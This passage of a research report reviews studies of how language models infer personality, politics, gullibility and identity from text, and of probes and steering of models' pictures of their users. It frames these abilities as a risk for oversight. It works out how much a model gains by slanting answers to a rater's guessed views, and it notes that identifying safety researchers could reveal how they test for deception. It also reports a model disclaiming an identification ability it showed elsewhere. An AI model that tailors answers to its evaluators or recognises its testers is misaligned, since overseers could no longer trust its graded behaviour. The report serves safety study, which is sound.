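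*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy at the high end. Seven models scored people's personalities from spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. Averaged over the models, the scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings of them usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study included more than 160 people, and the models often came closer to the self-ratings than friends or family did. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports similar agreement for symptoms of mental illness, with an average correlation of 0.42 from a few minutes of recorded speech.

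It is unclear why the interviews did so much worse. Zhu and colleagues stripped punctuation and capital letters from their transcripts, which removed some cues to style, and they measured the true traits with a ten-item questionnaire, which is noisy and so lowers every correlation. They also used smaller models and didn't average across several models. The subject matter probably mattered too, since people reveal more when they speak their mind freely than when they answer set questions about a stressful event.

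A chatbot can also ask questions to learn about a user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), the average correlation rose to 0.44 when a GPT-4 chatbot was instructed to draw out this information. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people answered 20 questions in short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.58. With so few participants, the true value behind the 0.38 could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

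As in the previous section, the last column below converts each correlation into the share of people the model would place in the correct half of the scale.

| Text | Correlation with self-report | Correct half of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook updates | 0.29 on average | 59% |
| Interviews | at most 0.25 | at most 58% |
| Brief diaries (symptoms) | 0.42 on average | 64% |
| Chats designed to reveal personality | 0.44 on average | 65% |
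| Twenty guided chats | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a model on more than 62,000 ChatGPT chats from 668 American and British users. Desmarais (2026) reported in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model was up to 60% accurate. Whether that is a good result depends on how many levels the researchers divided each trait into. The model also had the advantage of being trained for the task, and *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that such models agree with self-reports better than models without that training.

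Some traits are easier to infer from text than others. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots that had to infer a user's trait from the conversation with chatbots that knew the trait from the start. The chatbots that had to infer the trait adapted to the user about 40% as much as those that knew it. They came close to matching the informed chatbots with extraverted and neurotic users, but even the informed chatbots made almost no adaptation to introverted and emotionally stable users.

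### Politics, expertise, trust and gullibility

A model tailoring its answers to an evaluator would find their age or extraversion less useful than what they believe, how much they know about the subject and how readily they accept what they read. It could more easily get a good score for a weak argument if it knew whether the evaluator already agreed with the conclusion and whether they could spot the flaw. There is decent evidence on how well models infer political views, but very little on the rest.

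Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether GPT-4o and a small Llama model could tell Republicans from Democrats. They used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by the partisan forum where other members consistently upvoted them. On a measure where random guessing would score 0.5, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit from a single text, slightly better than trained classifiers.

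GPT-4o rated its confidence in its guesses from 1 to 5, and its score rose from about 0.5 at the lowest rating to above 0.8 at the highest. When the researchers combined each user's texts but counted only the most confident guesses, the score on Reddit reached 0.80 from texts that were not about politics. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more about people than those about music, sports or films, though references to Taylor Swift or Tesla were also informative.

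A model that could use its confidence this way could leave most answers alone and adjust only those where the cues were strong. But the test included only committed partisans, not moderates or people without a party. In the Indian part of Zaman and Garimella's data, where 212 people reported how they had voted in the 2024 election, the score for voting preference was only 0.52, lower than for age, religion or education. People also seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Of the messages in which donors revealed something personal, 1.5% concerned political views and 25% concerned jobs or education.

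That last figure is the best reason to think that models can judge expertise. They infer occupation and education fairly well, and people often mention both. A model that recognizes a nurse can assume that she knows about dosages. But these studies don't measure how well models infer knowledge of a particular subject, such as whether a rater comparing two proofs could find the gap in one of them, and a degree is a poor proxy for that knowledge.

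There is almost no evidence on how well models infer an author's trust. The questionnaire that Zhu and colleagues used includes the item "is generally trusting", and the models did relatively well on it, but the correlation was at most 0.27. The item also measures trust in other people, which may have little to do with trust in a chatbot's answers. Psychologists count it as part of agreeableness, which models tend to infer poorly. Agreeableness had the lowest correlation in the guided chats and the largest errors in the interviews.

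*Language Models Model Us* (2024) lists gullibility among the traits that matter more than demographics, because a system trying to deceive people would need to know what they would believe. The study covered only demographics because no dataset paired people's writing with a measure of their gullibility. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since. A model could perhaps make a rough guess from education, age and tone, but it would be relying on a stereotype of a gullible person, with no evidence that the stereotype identifies the right people.

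### Guesses without evidence

Models also guess an author's background when the text contains no clues about it. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions without such clues, including "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked for the author's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the author lived in a city. For the cruise question, one model answered that the author was female, white, well off, urban and highly educated, and justified the gender by claiming that women like planning trips.

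GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 assigned traits to nearly every author, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Model size didn't explain the difference, since some mid-sized models guessed more than larger ones. Across models, the guesses leaned towards men, white people, city dwellers and the well educated. Models often gave no real reason for guessing "male" but justified "female" by citing empathy or caregiving. Telling models to abstain when the evidence was missing removed most of the guesses.

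Panda and colleagues treat every guess as a failure, which is too strict, because the prompt called for guesses and "urban" is probably right more often than not for an unknown internet user. The questions had no real authors to check against, so the study measures whether models will guess, not how accurate they are. It does show that a model's confident profile can contain no information about the person. A model's description of a rater, even a fluent one with reasons, is therefore weak evidence until someone checks it.

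### The seventeen-year-old

Writing style can also mislead models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of the community-college students who wrote them. The question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old man wrote that happiness "has numerous interpretations depending on the person" and that he was content but unsure if he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home and having a full belly. A 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for the Vegas Golden Knights. Random guessing would match each answer correctly a third of the time.

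| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult | His age right without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

The weaker models apparently took formal, hedged prose as a sign of maturity. For the last column, the models had to estimate the teenager's age without any options to choose from. An estimate counted as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Even Claude Fable 5 was right only about a quarter of the time, so much of its success at matching must have come from comparing the three options. A chatbot isn't given a list of people its rater might be.

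Context raised some scores and lowered others. When the prompt mentioned that the texts came from a community-college biology final, Fable 5 dropped from 94% to 69%. A reminder that people adapt their writing to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84% and Fable 5 to 100%. Raters also adapt their writing because they know a company will read it, and a model that doesn't account for this will tend to misread them.

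Brianne Lee chose these texts because they defy the stereotype, and three texts can't establish how often models get ages wrong. She also didn't test how well people do at the same task, and many human readers would surely have attributed the hockey tickets to the teenager. The finding on confidence generalizes better. Only Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Yet GPT-4o's confidence was a good guide to whether it had guessed people's politics correctly, so a model's confidence may be reliable for one trait and not for another.

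### How a wrong guess changes an answer

Inaccurate guesses about a rater can still do harm, because they can shape a model's answers just as accurate ones can. An answer depends on the text the model has read and what it infers from that text, and the rater's real age or nationality has no separate influence. If fluent English leads a model to treat an engineer in Lahore as an American, it may answer a tax question by describing American tax forms, as it would for a real American.

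The same goes for tailoring. A model that softens its criticism for readers whose writing suggests they are sensitive will do so even when they aren't. Even if a model gets an evaluator's age wrong, it may still give them different answers from the ones their colleagues get.

A model can gain from acting on guesses that are only moderately accurate. If slanting an answer towards a rater's supposed politics gains one point when the guess is right and loses one when it is wrong, a model that is right 65% of the time gains an average of 0.3 points per answer. If it slants only the answers where it is confident, and is right on 80% of those, it gains an average of 0.6 points per slanted answer.

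Panda and colleagues examined whether three models' answers to neutral questions were related to the models' guesses about the user's gender. They compared each ordinary answer with one written for a man and one written for a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman, and the other gaps were smaller. The models may have been tailoring their answers to the guessed gender. But a question about cybersecurity could also lead a model both to guess "man" and to write a technical answer, without the guess affecting the answer. A test would have to change only the cue, as the first section described, to distinguish these explanations.

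## Can a model recognize an individual rater?

Recognizing a rater can give a model more information than any list of traits, because the model can then draw on whatever it has read by and about that person, including their published opinions and the mistakes they often complain about. But identifying an individual is much harder than guessing their age group, because there are far more people than age groups.

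People who experimented with early models noticed that the models could sometimes identify who wrote a text, and called the ability "truesight". In the best-known demonstration, janus, a pseudonymous forum user, took a LessWrong comment (about 300 words long, according to *Language Models Model Us*), added the words "comment by" and had GPT-4 predict what came next, using the base version from before OpenAI trained it to act as a chatbot. The model gave a probability of about 92% to gwern, the pen name of the prolific essayist who wrote the comment. For a comment by Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organization METR, the model gave the right name only about 6%. Two comments are weak evidence, and a LessWrong comment about language models has few plausible authors. But later tests have found a similar gap between people who have published a lot online and people who have published less.

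### Naming anonymous reviewers

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name peer reviewers, the scientists who judge other scientists' papers. Peer reviewers write down their judgments and usually expect to stay anonymous. They don't rate chatbots, but nobody seems to have tested a group more like raters on this scale.

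The 15,136 reviews, by 3,342 reviewers, came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access because he had co-chaired the conference's program, and he ran these experiments himself without showing the reviews to his colleagues. For each review, a model received the text and a prompt asking for its observations, its reasoning, a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. It had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples.

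The researchers ran much the same test on new papers about language processing, Reddit comments of at least 200 words, short stories and excerpts from novels. Any co-author's name counted as correct for a paper, but the model had to give the exact username for a Reddit comment.

| Model | ICML reviews | Papers | Reddit comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 46.2% | 31.1% | 32.0% |
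| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 34.7% | 16.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 31.7% | 10.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 22.5% | 5.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

A random pick from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right less than once in 3,000 tries. The ICML scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. If only exact matches count, Fable 5.2's score drops from 55.5% to 50.2%.

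Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76% when it was given that list and told to choose from it. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore picked the right name for about nine in ten of the reviews whose authors were on the list. A company's pool of raters may be much smaller than 3,672 people, although a model in training doesn't normally get a list of them.

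Fable 5.2 did almost as well with a short prompt as with the elaborate one. On 500 signed reviews from scientific journals, it correctly named 134 reviewers with the long prompt and 128 with little more than "Who wrote this text?" When the short question went through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the number fell to 47, because the model usually refused to name anyone or answered that it couldn't tell. It had named many of the same reviewers when asked without Claude Code. A model's claim that it can't identify someone is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

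### What gives a reviewer away

No model can have read the ICML reviews with the reviewers' names attached, because the conference never published them. So Fable 5.2 can't have been recalling who wrote a particular review. It must have matched the review to what it had learned about the reviewer from other text, such as their papers, blog posts or signed reviews. The models trained on text from several years after 2020, so they could also have learned from what the reviewers published later, which they couldn't do with a rater writing today. This later writing isn't essential, though, since the papers and Reddit comments in the other tests all date from after Opus 5.5's release.

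A model can arrive at a name by combining several weak clues. Suppose that 10,000 people might have written a review. If one in 40 of them works on the subject, one in 5 uses British spelling, one in 10 habitually asks for error bars and one in 5 would cite a certain little-known paper, then a review with all four features leaves

10,000 / (40 × 5 × 10 × 5) = 1 candidate.

These numbers are invented, and real clues overlap, so identifying someone in practice takes more of them. The method only works for people whose habits the model has learned. If its training data contains nothing by the reviewer who asks for error bars, that clue won't identify them, and may instead lead the model to a better-known researcher with the same habit.

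In one review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, for example, the reviewer wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", discussed whether economic growth makes people happier in the long run, and used British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Fable 5.2 cited all of these clues and named the right person with 27% confidence. Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer, but across the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and more often wrong when it mentioned the review's general layout.

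The subject of the reviewed paper doesn't explain the results. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the human-written journal reviews when it read the review, but for 2% when it saw only the reviewed paper's title and abstract. Subject matter helps more in identifying a paper's authors. When Opus 5.5 was given five keywords and asked who works on that topic, it named a co-author for 12% of 34 recent papers. It named one for 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and for 76% when it read the full text and was asked who wrote it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models given only titles and abstracts were much better than human researchers at narrowing down a paper's likely authors.

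Reviewers are much easier to identify when they cite their own work. In signed journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so these cases account for about a quarter of its correct answers. (A detection program classified about half of the reviews as AI-written, and the 17% would be higher if people had written them all.) A rater who asks a chatbot to explain or criticize the rater's own paper would give a similar clue.

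### Familiarity, length and effort

To see why models recognize some people and not others, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0.

Academic success predicted recognition much less well. The share of a reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 identified correlated only 0.13 with the reviewer's publication count and 0.11 with their citation count. It correlated 0.31 with how often the reviewer's name appears near the name of a major AI conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The researchers can't inspect the leading models' training data, so they can't show directly that exposure causes recognition. But one model's familiarity ratings also predicted which authors another model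 could name, as one would expect if both were trained on text by the same well-known people.

The pattern was just as clear outside science. Fable 5.2 named 2% of commenters who had posted nothing in the same Reddit community over a recent 12-month period, 13% of those with 1 to 50 posts and comments, and 69% of those with more than 500. It named 4% of the story authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and every author whose books had at least 10,000 ratings there.

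Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. In a smaller set of private reviews contributed by the researchers and two students, it identified the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries written by a senior organizer. Most messages to chatbots are shorter still. In the WildChat collection, the user typed a median of 45 words per conversation, according to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026).

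A model can partly make up for faint familiarity by reasoning for longer. On Reddit, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it was a little familiar with, although there were only 19 of these. Its accuracy on very familiar accounts was already about 88% at the lowest effort and hardly changed. A model using its reasoning to answer a question about equations is therefore more likely to recognize a famous rater whose writing it knows well than to work out who an obscure one is.

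### Knowing when it is right

Fable 5.2 was wrong about nearly half of the ICML reviews, but its stated confidence is a fairly good guide to which of its guesses are right. On the public texts (papers, stories, Reddit comments and journal reviews), it was right 27% of the time overall. It stated a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct, so only about 7% of the rest were.

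To act only on its good guesses, though, a model would have to know that when it states 25% confidence, its accuracy is closer to 87%, and nothing in the study shows that it knows this. Other models' stated confidence was less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 52% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. The researchers don't report these figures for the ICML reviews.

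Recognition was also consistent. Fable 5.2 judged the Reddit comments five times, and of the 96 comments by the 39 users it recognized best, it attributed 93% correctly every time. A model that recognizes an evaluator once can probably recognize them in the next session too.

### Raters a model has never heard of

A model can learn to recognize even a rater who has published nothing, if it trains on enough of their work. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* using BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They used three datasets of sentences or questions that crowd workers had written to train and test language models. For each dataset, they trained BERT to identify whether an example came from one of the five workers who had written the most, and which one, or from someone else.

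They scored the results by F1, where 1 is perfect. In CommonsenseQA, a set of about 11,000 questions, scores for the five workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The busiest of them had written 17% of the questions, so always guessing that worker would have scored only about 0.29. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, BERT scored 0.8 for a worker who had written 24% of the examples. It did much worse on MNLI, a set of about 400,000 examples written by 380 workers, with all five scores below 0.5.

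A single short question was thus enough for BERT to recognize some workers, whereas Fable 5.2 did poorly on much longer texts by unfamiliar writers. But BERT had only six possible answers and was trained on hundreds of labelled examples from the busiest workers. Geva and colleagues also didn't separate the workers' style from their choice of subject.

They did find that knowing who wrote a question can help a model answer it. When they gave BERT each worker's ID along with the question, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, and it also improved on the other two datasets. Training can therefore reward a model for recognizing who wrote a question, even if nobody wants it to.

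*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a newer test on ratings. Four people judged the same pairs of sentences, saying whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each judgment in writing. This resembles a rater picking an answer and adding a critique. Simple classifiers identified the writer of a single judgment and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With an average over 50 judgments by the same person, they were right 96% of the time. All four people had judged the same material, so the classifiers can't have relied on who worked on which topic. They had to use each person's habits, such as how often they chose "neither", how long their explanations were and how often they wrote "I".

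These classifiers were built only to tell four people apart, which is a very small pool. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a leading model can recognize the raters in a preference dataset. Part of the reason is that many public datasets don't record which rater made which choice, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *PromptPrint* (2026) studies prompts instead of ratings and tries to recognize 1,034 ChatGPT users by how they open a conversation.

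A program can also identify the writer of a text without prior information about them if it has something else they wrote to compare. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested this on signed journal reviews by scientists who had also published papers on the same platform. They removed the names and had a program look for the reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 papers in the same broad field, using each paper's title and abstract and its authors' replies to their own reviewers. The program ranked the right paper first for 35% of reviews, or 56% when a stronger language model made the final ranking, compared with 0.5% for a random order.

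A model working as an agent on an AI company's files may read documents and messages that staff have signed, and could compare them with an unsigned instruction from an overseer to infer who wrote it. This is speculation, since Wang and Luo tested only scientific reviews and used a program built for the purpose.

### Adding a search engine

Identification becomes easier still when a model can search the web, as many chatbots and agents now can, though this goes beyond inference from text alone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a language model summarize each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent the redacted summary. The agent correctly named 226 users, named the wrong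 person for 25 and mostly abstained on the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues also tried transcripts in which scientists had told an AI interviewer how they use AI in their work. These are closer to what raters write, since the scientists were talking to a chatbot. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified 9, got 2 wrong, and refused or abstained on the rest. They had to check these matches by hand and aren't sure of the exact figure.

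Larger tests matched profiles without web search. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarized the accounts, a search step picked the 100 most similar ones, and stronger models chose among those and checked the choice. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. The search step alone found 4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. The system relied mainly on facts that people had mentioned in passing, such as their jobs, schools and cities.

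People who link their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most. People who reveal more detail are also easier to find. When the researchers matched Reddit users' film discussions across communities, they found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct. Some of the forum posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. But extra reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 recall people it had barely memorized, which weakens this argument.

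*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that was given anonymized ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. It correctly named one of them by combining hints about a place, a research topic, publications and career moves. This shows that ordinary chats can contain enough detail to identify someone, though one success doesn't show how often an agent would manage it.

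### Three kinds of evaluator

What follows for raters and overseers is inference, because Desai and colleagues didn't test anyone who rates or supervises a model.

A model is unlikely to recognize a paid rater with little public writing, such as the maths teacher whose invented message appeared in the first section. It has probably never read anything that it could connect with the teacher's name, so its chance of naming the teacher from that message is close to zero. A better model wouldn't do much better without having read the teacher's writing. The main exception would be a teacher who posts constantly on a forum, whom the model might know by a username. Otherwise, the greater risk to the teacher's anonymity comes from training on many of their messages, which could teach a model to recognize their habits without learning their name.

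Whether a model could recognize a domain expert, such as a chemist hired to write difficult questions and judge the answers, is less clear. Most such experts have published something, but few are well known. The best comparison may be the private reviews that the researchers and two students contributed. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four. Those six people work in AI, about which the models probably have more information than about chemistry, and their reviews were much longer than a typical prompt. A model would probably recognize the chemist only occasionally from a short question, and more often if the question concerned the chemist's own research. The chemist's written critiques would reveal more, but the model normally doesn't receive them before it answers.

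Of the three, a well-published safety researcher is the easiest to recognize. Researchers who test models for deception or write about how to supervise them often publish papers, blog posts and long forum comments, much of which is likely to be in the training data. Relatively few people design such tests, so the subject of a test also narrows the list of candidates. If such a researcher questions a model by hand for an hour, or pastes in a page of their own notes, the 76% that Fable 5.2 reached on the reviewers most familiar to it is a reasonable guide to its chance of naming them when asked. The chance would be much lower for a one-line instruction, program-generated prompts, or a system prompt that several people had edited. Rewording a text with another model also lowers the chance, though not to zero in Desai and colleagues' tests.

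A model can sometimes identify a person from account information, without recognizing their writing. In an early run, Desai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code had passed the account holder's email address to the model, which quoted it when attributing a text by that person. For this reason, they ran nearly all of their later tests without Claude Code. A safety researcher who tests a model through such a tool may reveal their name to it with the first message.

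Recognizing the safety researcher would also be unusually informative, because the model's training data may include their published account of which behaviours they consider warning signs and how they test for them. Identifying the chemist, by comparison, reveals which field they know best.

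## Do models form a picture of the user unasked, and does it change their answers?

In most of the studies so far, researchers directly asked a model for an author's traits or name. Raters and overseers rarely do that, so anything the model infers about them is hidden unless it affects the answer. The most direct way to look for such inferences is to examine the model's internals.

### How a probe works, and how steering tests it

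As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the list has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Researchers run many conversations through the model, record the activations at one layer, label each conversation by whether the user is, say, a teacher, and let the training software find a weight for each number. For a new conversation with activations h and weights w, the probe's estimate is

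P(teacher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With three activations instead of thousands, h = (0.5, −1, 1) and w = (2, 1, 1) give a sum of 1 and an estimate of 73%.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but not that the model uses it. Most of what is in the text leaves some trace in the activations, so a probe could find clues to the user's age even if the model hasn't inferred it.

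Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing its activations while it writes, a method called steering. They add a multiple α of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. In the example, subtracting w once gives (−1.5, −2, 0), and the probe's estimate drops below 1%. If the model then stops offering classroom tips in response to the same conversation text, the direction influences its answers.

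### Is the information there before anyone asks?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both techniques to that version of Llama 2. They had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models role-play thousands of users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. One set of probes read the activations after the researchers had added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is", which practically ask the model about the user, and got 94% to 98% right. A second set is the relevant one for whether a model forms a picture of its user unasked, because it read the activations at the end of the user's own last message, with nothing added. It still got 91% to 96% right.

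Role-played users are close to caricatures, though, because the instructions called for conversations that reflected the trait. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without a floor, which is the score a simple method reaches from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best score anyone could reach from the full text. What counts is how much of the gap the probe covers:

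share of the gap = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the dashboard study's conversations, simple word counts do as well as the probes. The probes' high scores therefore don't show that the model had inferred anything about its users, since the probes may have picked up only traces of telltale words. But the similar scores don't rule out such inference, because every method does well on a task this easy. Chen and colleagues point out that the probes' accuracy generally rose in the deeper layers, which is weak evidence that they detected more than the words themselves.

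A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of cue and try it on another. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and social class on 2,500 synthetic prompts in which users stated these traits outright. Each prompt also mentioned somebody with different traits ("I'm poor, my neighbor is rich"), so a probe that only detected the word "rich" would have failed. They then applied the probes to messages that revealed only a name, a job or a hobby, using four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters.

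The probes generalized well to indirect cues such as names and jobs. In Magistral, a French model, the probe put a randomly chosen pair of typical male and female first names in the right order 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the three larger models, the probes' gender readings correlated between 0.79 and 0.87 with the share of women in each occupation, and their readings of social class correlated between 0.40 and 0.70 with hourly wages. A word counter trained on "I'm a woman" could not have inferred gender from a user's mention of being a plumber, so these probes must have detected information the model itself had added.

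That something may be less than a belief about the user. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the gender readings for jobs correlated 0.80 with how often the people doing those jobs in the training text were women. Perhaps the word "nurse" has a female association, whoever uses it. The training prompts guard against this to some extent, but the test messages were all single invented statements, such as a user mentioning that they ride a skateboard.

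Probes trained on outright statements do badly on real conversations, which are messier. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 (out of 1) on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. The researchers labelled each conversation with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, but the probes read activations from the conversation alone. Much of the information the model needed to answer those questions was therefore in its activations before anyone asked them.

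Their 13 attributes include some that would matter more to a model facing an evaluator than age or gender does, such as trust in AI, tolerance of errors, and whether the person wants the truth or confirmation. The study has no record of what the users were really like, so it can't show whether the models judged trust correctly. It does suggest that they judged it crudely. The directions for trusting, error-tolerant, conversational and well-meaning users almost coincided, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical. These models hardly distinguished a sceptical user from a hostile one. (More than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which the four traits may well go together, so the choice of data may be partly responsible.)

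Some evidence also comes from larger commercial models. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2026) describes a pair of models trained together. One turns a Claude model's activations into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions included traits of the user such as gender. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

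### Changing the picture changes the answer

For each trait, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, steering it towards opposite kinds of user, and asked GPT-4 to judge which answer went with which kind. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait.

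Some of the changes were to the content of the answers rather than their style. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A participant in the same study asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set the status to "low", and received an eight-day one.

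Other studies found similar effects. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered models along the direction for race, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from changed from France to Nigeria or the reverse. Holmov and colleagues compressed the user information into 128 numbers and steered with those. In Llama 3.1, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted trait, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. It also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits, so the method is imprecise. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, steering a model towards the user's true age group made its reports of that age group more accurate, and steering it away made them less accurate.

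These experiments show that the models can act on information about the user. They are weak evidence of how much the models do so in practice, because a researcher can push activations further than any ordinary message would. A model that denies the existence of flights under a strong push might treat rich and poor users almost alike when spelling is its only clue to their wealth.

### A picture that predicts the model better than the person

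A model's unprompted picture of a user can be as wrong as the guess it gives when asked, but it still shapes the model's answers. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore measure what they call a revealed belief. They ask the model a question whose answer depends on where the user lives, rather than asking for the location directly. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that answers in euros has revealed an assumption about where the user lives.

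They also trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in the original's activations and answers questions about them in plain language, such as what the model assumes about the user's gender. The test most relevant to this report used PRISM, a dataset of real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, collected to study human feedback. With Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it predicted the model's behavior better than it predicted the user's gender.

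Asking directly worked much worse with the larger 70B version. Its answers gave the right gender at most 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the decoder. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models get more capable. That fits the earlier finding that Claude Code usually declined to name reviewers whom the same model could name elsewhere.

The method of revealed beliefs is fragile, however. Requests for a story about the user nearly always produced one about a woman, whatever the conversation. Only two requests, for a Wikipedia-style summary and for an obituary, gave usable results on PRISM. They worked only for gender and the smaller model, and the researchers kept only conversations in which both requests gave the same answer.

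In the dashboard study, 19 volunteers chatted with Llama 2 while a display showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display listed him as female, which was apparently what the model had inferred.

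### Same question, different person

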